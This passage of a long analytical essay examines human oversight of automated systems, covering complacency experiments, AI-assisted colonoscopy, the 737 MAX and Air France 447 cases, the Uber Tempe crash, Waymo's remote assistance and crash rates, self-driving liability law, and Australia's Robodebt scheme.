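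*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes more fully what appears to be the first of the study's two experiments. Each of the 24 participants completed twelve ten-minute blocks, each with 16 gauge faults. In the constant condition, the automation caught 14 faults in every block for half of the group and 9 for the other half. In the variable condition, the number caught alternated between 14 and 9. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

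The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable group did better in every later one. Overall, the variable group detected about 82% of the faults that the automation missed, compared with about 33% for the constant group. When the researchers switched off the automatic detection for the last two blocks, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

When the automation's reliability stayed constant, its level made surprisingly little difference. People whose system missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose system missed two. This counts against the idea that people become inattentive simply because failures are rare. The researchers' explanation is that people form an early opinion of a machine and stop questioning that opinion if the machine's performance doesn't change.

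In the 1993 study, people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task. That complicates Bainbridge's claim about half an hour of attention, although each session lasted only 30 minutes. When participants also had to steer and manage fuel, they seem to have neglected the gauges because those tasks needed their attention and the automation appeared to be working. Pilots also have other work to do. Complacency therefore differs from approval fatigue, in which a person stops paying attention because too many requests need a response.

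We cannot estimate from this experiment how often a pilot would miss an autopilot failure. Even the better version of its automation missed one fault in eight, far more than any airline would accept, and the participants were not professionals. However, the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. The review also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

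### Endoscopists after AI

The best-known recent study of skill loss involved a learned AI system. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The AI marks suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then carried out some examinations with AI and some without.

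The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after:

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, it affected their work even when they knew they had no AI to rely on, which would be a different problem from complacency towards a machine that is running.

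The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so other changes could explain some or all of the difference. The researchers adjusted for several patient characteristics but could not rule out others. The number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The detection rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI arrived, which suggests that something else about the patients or the work had changed.

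Three months also seems a short time for doctors with this much experience to lose a skill. They may instead have changed how they searched the screen, and could perhaps return to their old habits quickly. The study did not follow them long enough to find out. Its results are a good reason to run a controlled trial, but weak evidence of how much skill doctors in general lose by using AI.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

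The pilots of Air France 447 knew that their autopilot existed, but Boeing had not told 737 MAX pilots about MCAS, fixed-rule software that could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal tail. MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle more like earlier 737s at high angles of attack. The original version relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 soon after takeoff from Jakarta. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company assumed that pilots would treat any malfunction as a "runaway stabiliser", a known fault, and follow the existing procedure of using two switches to cut power to the tail's motor. Another crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before, with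 help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. The procedure could work, but only if the crew recognised the fault among several other alarms.

Boeing's safety assessment also relied on the doubtful assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

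After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the procedure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. These steps did not prevent the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157 people. That crew did use the cut-out switches, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. When they restored electrical power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

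In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the Lion Air crew lacked epistemic access. The Ethiopian crew had more of it but had lost most of their causal power. Better-informed pilots would have helped, but the redesign the FAA approved in 2020 depends less on them. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up. The FAA also required simulator training.

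### Safer flying, and the answers to Bainbridge

Airlines have nonetheless become much safer as cockpits have become more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), estimate the worldwide risk that a passenger who boards a flight will die in an accident or attack. It was one in 350,000 in 1968–1977, one in 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 between the first and last of these periods, even though the last includes both MAX crashes.

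Better engines, weather forecasting, air traffic control and accident investigation also made flying safer over the same decades, but automation is very unlikely to have made it more dangerous overall. Anyone who wants to remove autopilots because of Air France 447 has to count the accidents that tired pilots would have caused by flying every ocean crossing by hand.

Bainbridge accepted that automation could do much of the job better than people, so this objection does not refute her argument. She was concerned with the failures that remain, and she suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. A falling accident rate fits that view if airlines make the investment.

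To keep operators in practice, Bainbridge proposed letting them control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them simulator sessions if that was impractical. In a 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who alternated between manual and automated control about every ten minutes showed no lasting loss when they returned to manual work. This is somewhat encouraging, but ten minutes is far too short to test the kind of skill loss Bainbridge feared.

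In the summer of 2009, Air France added a simulator session on unreliable airspeed, including high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. BEA asked the European regulator, EASA, to require regular practice of such manoeuvres and to have trainers surprise pilots, because crews usually knew which failure was coming. Since 2019, US airlines have had to use simulators to train pilots to recover from full stalls.

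Bainbridge also wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". BEA's recommendations on cockpit design apply the same idea. BEA asked EASA to consider a specific warning when the computers detect a problem such as blocked probes, and to decide when a visual stall signal should accompany the audible warning. It called for a review of the rule that silenced the stall warning at very low measured speeds. It also asked EASA to reconsider whether flight directors should reappear without any action by the crew.

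Other changes made the original fault less likely, which helps even a crew that would handle it badly. By 11 June 2009, ten days after the crash, Air France had replaced the type of probe used on flight 447 on all its A330s and A340s. EASA later banned that type from both models.

Training still cannot cover every failure. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and BEA found that even losing airspeed readings produces too many combinations of symptoms for pilots to rehearse them all. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for solving problems. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to use their own judgment when the instructions don't cover a problem.

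### The trials of Air France and Airbus

BEA does not assign blame, so criminal responsibility was left to the French courts, where the case has lasted 17 years so far. Investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, an appeal chamber sent Air France and Airbus to trial in 2021, and a lower court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), the lower court found that the companies had been imprudent but saw no indisputable causal link between their errors and the crash.

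Prosecutors appealed, although they had asked the lower court to drop the charges. The appeal was a full retrial that ran from September to November 2025. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum.

The two courts differed over how to treat the pilots' mistakes. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that the presiding appeal judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The appeal court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". Both companies had denied criminal liability and blamed pilot error, a defence that would have left most of the blame with three dead pilots. This is close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled.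 The airline pilots' union SNPL welcomed the verdict in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

BEA's findings support much of the court's reasoning. Airbus and Air France knew before the crash that ice could block the probes, and Air France had fitted the first of its aircraft with a newer model on 30 May 2009, two days before flight 447 was lost. BEA also found that crews had repeatedly failed to use the airspeed procedure and that nobody had identified and corrected the problem. But it included the regulators in that criticism, and EASA had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to require new probes. BEA also listed the pilots' inputs among the events that led to the crash. "Solely" may be defensible as a judgment about how criminal guilt divides between the companies and the crew, but it is too strong as an account of what caused the accident.

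The convictions may be overturned, as both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the verdict contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' earlier position. A lawyer for the families said there could be another full retrial if the high court found fault with the judgment, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

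## Driverless cars: from a safety driver to no driver

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Prosecutors charged only Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat. By contrast, a French appeal court held two companies, and not the pilots, responsible for the loss of flight 447.

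Self-driving cars combine learned AI with fixed rules. Learned software typically identifies objects from sensor data and predicts how they will move, while engineers set limits, such as how hard the car may brake. In Tempe, both the learned software and the fixed rules failed, and the safety driver failed to catch the problems.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own driving system. The system had been in control for about 19 minutes when the car approached Herzberg at 45 mph as she crossed where there was no crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

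| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software labels her a vehicle outside the car's path | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; the software predicts that it will stay still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | |
| 2.6 | The label changes to "bicycle", soon with a predicted path along the next lane | |
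| 1.5 | The label returns to "unknown object", now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | The label returns to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; a one-second block on braking begins | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | The block ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

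The sensors had detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before the software identified an emergency. The software predicted an object's path by comparing its successive positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object, though she was walking steadily across the road. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people who cross away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to expect such people, though, and operators met them routinely.

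Uber's engineers had also restricted emergency braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required harder braking than their limits allowed, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no warning that it had begun. If the car still could not avoid the collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

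The one-second delay, which has attracted much of the attention, was only part of the problem. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the system's maximum. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, a car that started braking within those limits 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at 30 mph or more. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been a little over 20 mph. The software's failure to predict her path in the previous four seconds mattered more. Uber later ran the same events through newer software, which started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

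The Volvo's factory system could warn of a collision and brake by itself, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse. Still, Uber and Volvo had solved both conflicts by the time testing resumed nine months after the crash, which suggests Uber could have kept this protection from the start.

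### The operator and her employer

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash.

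The safety driver had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Parasuraman and colleagues had measured in the laboratory 25 years earlier. Investigators found that nothing would have blocked the view of Herzberg from the driver's seat for the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or lessen the impact.

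When Vasquez started her training in 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat ready to take over, and the other used a laptop to note anything unusual. That autumn Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more test cars. The company argued that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough to combine with watching the road. But the second person could also watch the road, and a colleague's presence made it harder for the operator to spend half an hour watching television.

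Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, those checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

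The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to address their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). ABC15 reported that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

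Vasquez is not a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a clear view of the road, so she had far more control than the Ethiopian pilots who could not move their aircraft's tail by hand. However, Uber had made her the main protection against a collision, removed her colleague and switched off the car's own emergency brakes. The prosecution punished only her lapse of attention, and not the decisions by Uber that had made such a lapse so dangerous.

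### Cars that ask for help

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. In February 2026 it had more than 3,000 cars and provided over 400,000 trips a week. People in distant control centres can help the cars, and Waymo's letter to Senator Ed Markey (2026) gives the fullest account of how this works.

When the driving software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for more information to an available worker certified for that type of question. The worker might check whether the car is clean or suggest a way round an obstacle. Workers usually reply within seconds, then return to a pool to wait for a request from another car. The software compares any suggestion with current conditions and can delay or reject it. In one example, a car waited for a cyclist to pass before taking the path a worker had proposed.

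Remote workers cannot steer, accelerate or brake the car in traffic. Waymo has built one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to move off the road at 2 mph. As of February 2026, Waymo had used this tool only in training.

About 70 remote workers are on duty at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. That is one worker for every 43 cars in the fleet, although not all the cars are on the road at once. Waymo treats the exact ratio as a trade secret. It also keeps confidential how often cars send requests for help, but says that the rate per mile is falling and that the software resolves most requests before a worker answers.

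The arrangement avoids the problem Vasquez had, because no one has to keep watching a machine that usually works. Workers answer one question at a time, and Waymo measures the correctness and speed of their answers. A more likely danger is that workers will approve requests too quickly, especially when there are many.

Remote assistance also depends on the software detecting when it is uncertain. In Tempe, Uber's software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, although its label for the pedestrian had kept changing before then. A similar car with remote assistance might have requested help earlier, but only if engineers had programmed it to treat such changes as a sign of uncertainty. Even then, an answer that took several seconds could have come too late. Waymo accepts this limit and leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

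Other companies divide the work in similar ways. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, told Senator Markey that its lorries should remain safe even if nobody answers a request for help, for instance by pulling off the motorway. But Markey's office (2026) says that companies vary in their safety practices and disclose little about them. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey wants federal safety officials to investigate.

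### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes the software sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

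Waymo (2026) later told California's public utilities regulator that the cars waited at the junction until somebody answered. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, but staff or emergency workers had to move the rest.

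A queue can form quickly. Suppose 70 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits. If 200 arrive, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after five minutes a car making a new request will wait more than two minutes for a worker. The real staff also had to serve cars in other cities, and some workers could not answer every type of question.

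Seventy workers can look after thousands of cars because the cars normally need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of them needed help with the same problem at once. They also got in one another's way, and according to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, treating each car as independent makes such a jam harder to clear. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the disruption an "operational management failure".

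A stationary Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, one of which lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. A stalled car delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city could not fully separate the effects of Waymo's cars from those of the power cut, and its staff had more urgent work than recording them.

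The city had already seen warning signs, although Waymo called the circumstances novel. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the remote worker at a dark junction was a gate, because the car did not move until the worker answered. Waymo had planned for cars that lost their connection to find a place to pull over, but these cars were still connected to workers who were too busy to reply. The cars stopped as a precaution, but stopping was dangerous for a patient waiting for the ambulance.

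Waymo responded by reducing the need for human approval. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context, so they send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Both changes seem sensible, since human drivers cross dark junctions without asking for approval. They may not help in an earthquake, when a car could face blocked roads and damaged bridges as well as dark lights. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but refused to say how many remote workers it had for each car or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

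### Crash rates without a driver

Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, according to the company's results for more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, up to the end of June 2026. Its cars were in 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault. They were also in 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

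The company's detailed figures from the previous quarter, which cover 220.6 million miles, show the rates behind such percentages:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% fewer |

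Waymo takes the human rates from police records for the same areas and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7 and Waymo's cars would still have 73% fewer injury crashes. The comparison doesn't fully account for the time of day. It also covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars, so it doesn't show that Waymo's software is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

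Waymo produced these figures itself, although its methods have appeared in peer-reviewed journals and its crash reports are public. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, made a separate comparison, though Waymo's website lists the institute's chief research officer among the company's research partners. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

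Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. These city figures are imprecise because the whole study included only 64 driverless crashes. The evidence on injury crashes is more convincing, because two analyses with different methods and periods found reductions of 81% and 82%.

Deaths are too rare to support a firm conclusion. About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet with an average record would be involved in about three deaths over 270 million miles. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads it has already mapped. The figures also don't show how safe other firms' cars are. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company published its driverless mileage.

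Federal investigations in 2026 raised problems that a crash rate can hide. In January the NTSB opened an inquiry into Waymo cars that had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The local school district had reported about 20 violations, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Passing a stopped school bus seldom causes a crash, so a car could do it repeatedly and keep an excellent crash record until it hit a child. The same month, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating the collision. Waymo said that the child had minor injuries and that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

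These cases justify investigation, but they don't cancel out hundreds of avoided injuries. On present evidence, replacing average human drivers with Waymo's cars on the roads where they operate would very probably make those roads safer.

### Supervision moves to the company

Removing the safety driver can make a car safer because it forces the company to solve problems it could otherwise leave to that person. Uber expected its safety driver, Vasquez, to handle emergencies in which the car would not brake. A company without a safety driver has to make the car brake for itself, and it cannot blame an inattentive operator if the car fails to brake.

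Partly automated driving may be harder for people than driving without automation, which gives them a reason to watch the road, or riding in a robotaxi, where they don't need to. Driver-assistance systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise do much of the driving but require a person to stay alert. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising these systems wears down attention and that many drivers trust them too much.

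However, a human driver also understands and moves the car when a firefighter waves at it to go. With driverless cars in San Francisco, firefighters had to try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car, and sometimes move it themselves. Public employees whom Waymo did not pay were therefore doing some of the supervision. City officials and Waymo agreed at the March hearing that this arrangement relied too heavily on first responders.

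A company can supervise its cars in ways that no driver can, such as by studying one car's mistake and changing the software in all of them, or by hiring more staff when requests pile up. But a bad update or a shortage of remote workers can also affect the whole fleet at once, whereas human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. A regulator therefore needs to examine the company's staffing and emergency plans as well as the behaviour of individual cars. San Francisco's transport agency has asked California to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and to let cities see where and for how long cars stop.

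### Who gets the ticket

Traffic law assumes that a car has a driver. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to ticket. When nobody is in the driver's seat, the state's Vehicle Code defines the operator as the person who causes the autonomous technology to engage, and under the code a "person" can be a company. But this definition did not give police a practical way to penalise a moving violation.

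A California law, AB 1777, has filled part of the gap since July 2026. When a car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, an officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which in Waymo's case means Waymo. The company must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine or penalty points, but the DMV can restrict or suspend the permits that driverless cars need.

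AB 1777 also covers some of what went wrong during the power cut. Companies must keep an emergency line for first responders and give each driverless car a two-way voice link. When officials send an electronic message closing an area, the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. On the night of the power cut, a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo 21 minutes after the city's first message to avoid a fire in Chinatown.

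Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out more fully who is responsible. Before a car can legally drive itself, the government must authorise it, and a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's statistics.

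Under the Act, some cars must have a "user-in-charge", a person who sits at the controls and must take over if the car signals them to. While the car is driving itself, that person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives, so they would not get the ticket if it ran a red light. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car gives a proper warning to take over and they do nothing, they lose the immunity when the warning period ends. Other cars, including robotaxis, can travel without a user-in-charge, but a licensed operator, which will normally be a company, must oversee the journey.

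Regulators can fine the responsible company, order it to correct a fault, or suspend its authorisation, instead of ticketing a passenger. Companies and some senior managers can also be prosecuted for withholding safety information or giving false safety information. The Act provides for independent inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the BEA and the NTSB do. The government aims to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

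The new immunity would not protect a test operator in Vasquez's position. Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately. A test car that needs a safety driver therefore still has a human driver under British law.

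## Australian welfare decisions: Robodebt and the aged-care assessment tool

A driverless car's mistake is usually visible at once, but someone who receives a letter about an automated welfare decision may be unable to tell that the decision is wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to demand repayment of benefits, often from people who owed nothing. Since November 2025, it has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much subsidised home care an older person can have. People wrote the rules for both systems without machine learning, and the most damaging rule in Robodebt was a simple division.

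### Checking debts by hand

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings as they go. Employers separately tell the tax office what they paid each worker, sometimes only as a total for the year. For some years before 2015, the Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the two sets of figures to find discrepancies.

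A discrepancy was only a reason to investigate further. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that reproduces much of the official inquiry's overview, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see if there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay information. The department might raise a debt only after these steps.

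In Baum and Laux's terms, the officer was a gate, because no debt existed until somebody had worked through the file. This was slow and left most discrepancies unexamined, but the Royal Commission thought the roughly 20,000 files reviewed each year had probably already yielded most of the money that people really owed.

### What Robodebt automated

In early 2015 DHS proposed to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. Its officers would have needed 43 years to examine them at the old rate. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure, and the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

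The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. Take the recipient's income for the year from tax office records.
2. Divide it evenly among the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare each fortnight's share with what the recipient reported at the time.
4. Invite the recipient to disprove any apparent under-reporting.
5. If the recipient does not, demand repayment.

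The department had sometimes averaged income before, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their real earnings. Under Robodebt, it averaged income by default when nobody supplied better information. It could also add a 10% penalty, take the money from a tax refund and use debt collectors.

In September 2016 the department expanded the online version from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week. It was opening as many cases in a week as its officers had reviewed in a year.

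Many people did not answer the letters. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, and some of the rest had probably moved house or stopped checking an old online account. Others logged in and confirmed their employer's annual figure, which was correct, but the department did not warn them that it would then average that figure. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised debts from averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme. Losing contact with a recipient under Robodebt led to a debt, whereas in the most cautious arrangement for industrial boilers a lost connection shuts the boiler down.

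Robodebt made recipients responsible for catching its errors, which was hard for them to do. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, and the scheme's designers had left the compliance division's phone number off the first letters to push people online. So many people still needed help that the department had to bring in many temporary staff.

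### The averaging error

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 13. She claims benefit only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year, and the system divides this by 26.

| | Each of 13 fortnights in work | Each of 13 fortnights on benefit |
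|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she claimed | None | Full rate |
| Income she appears to have hidden | None | A$1,000 |

Averaging adds A$1,000 of false income to every fortnight she was on benefit. It also removes A$1,000 from every fortnight she worked, but that doesn't help her, because she claimed no benefit in those fortnights.

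The size of the false debt depends on the benefit's rules. In a simplified version, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and a recipient loses 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850 although she owes nothing, and a 10% penalty brings the demand to A$6,435.

Someone who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and reported none of it would have the same annual total, but would really owe the money. The annual figure cannot show which case applies, just as a thermostat's reading cannot show whether a room is cold because of an open window or a hard frost. Payslips or a call to the employer could show this, which is why officers had asked for pay details before raising a debt.

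Accurate employment dates would have fixed this example, since A$26,000 divided by the 13 fortnights she worked is A$2,000. The system often averaged income over the period the employer had given, but employers could give the whole financial year. Even exact dates would not have helped a casual worker whose hours changed from week to week.

The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on a person's actual income in each fortnight, so that somebody who earns nothing for a while gets help during that time. Robodebt used average income instead, so it did not measure entitlement as the Act defines it.

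### Five years of warnings

Lawyers in government identified this problem before the scheme started. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* traces the warnings from then until the government gave way:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advise that averaging may be inconsistent with the law | The proposal goes to Cabinet in March 2015 without mentioning averaging |
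| December 2016 | The main body for community welfare groups writes to the minister about inaccurate debts | Ministers defend the scheme and attack its critics |
| Various dates | Members of the appeals tribunal set debts aside because an average cannot prove income | DHS deals with the individual cases and otherwise ignores the decisions |
| August 2018 | Draft advice from an outside law firm finds the method impermissible | Nobody finalises the advice or acts on it |
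| March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that averaging cannot establish a debt in a case before the Federal Court | DHS recalculates that debt as nil, but agrees to consult the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaged income alone cannot support a debt | The government stops relying on averaging alone in November |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could have ended the scheme much earlier. He opened an inquiry in early 2017. DSS gave his office a new legal opinion supporting averaging as a last resort and, when pressed for the 2014 advice, falsely said that the scheme had changed since then. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Ministers cited that conclusion for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

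Opacity explains little of the failure to oversee Robodebt, although it is a common explanation for such failures with learned AI. A competent person could understand the averaging rule in a minute. Peter Whiteford, who later analysed the averaging for the Royal Commission, worked out the flaw and wrote about it in 2017. He recalls in an Austaxpolicy article that he thought the benefits agency "couldn't possibly have done that". The people who understood the rule either lacked the authority to stop it or chose to let it continue.

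### The cost, and who was at fault

Robodebt affected about 450,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Some went without food. Two men, Rhys Cauzzo and Jarrad Madgwick, died by suicide after receiving debt notices, and their mothers spent years seeking answers.

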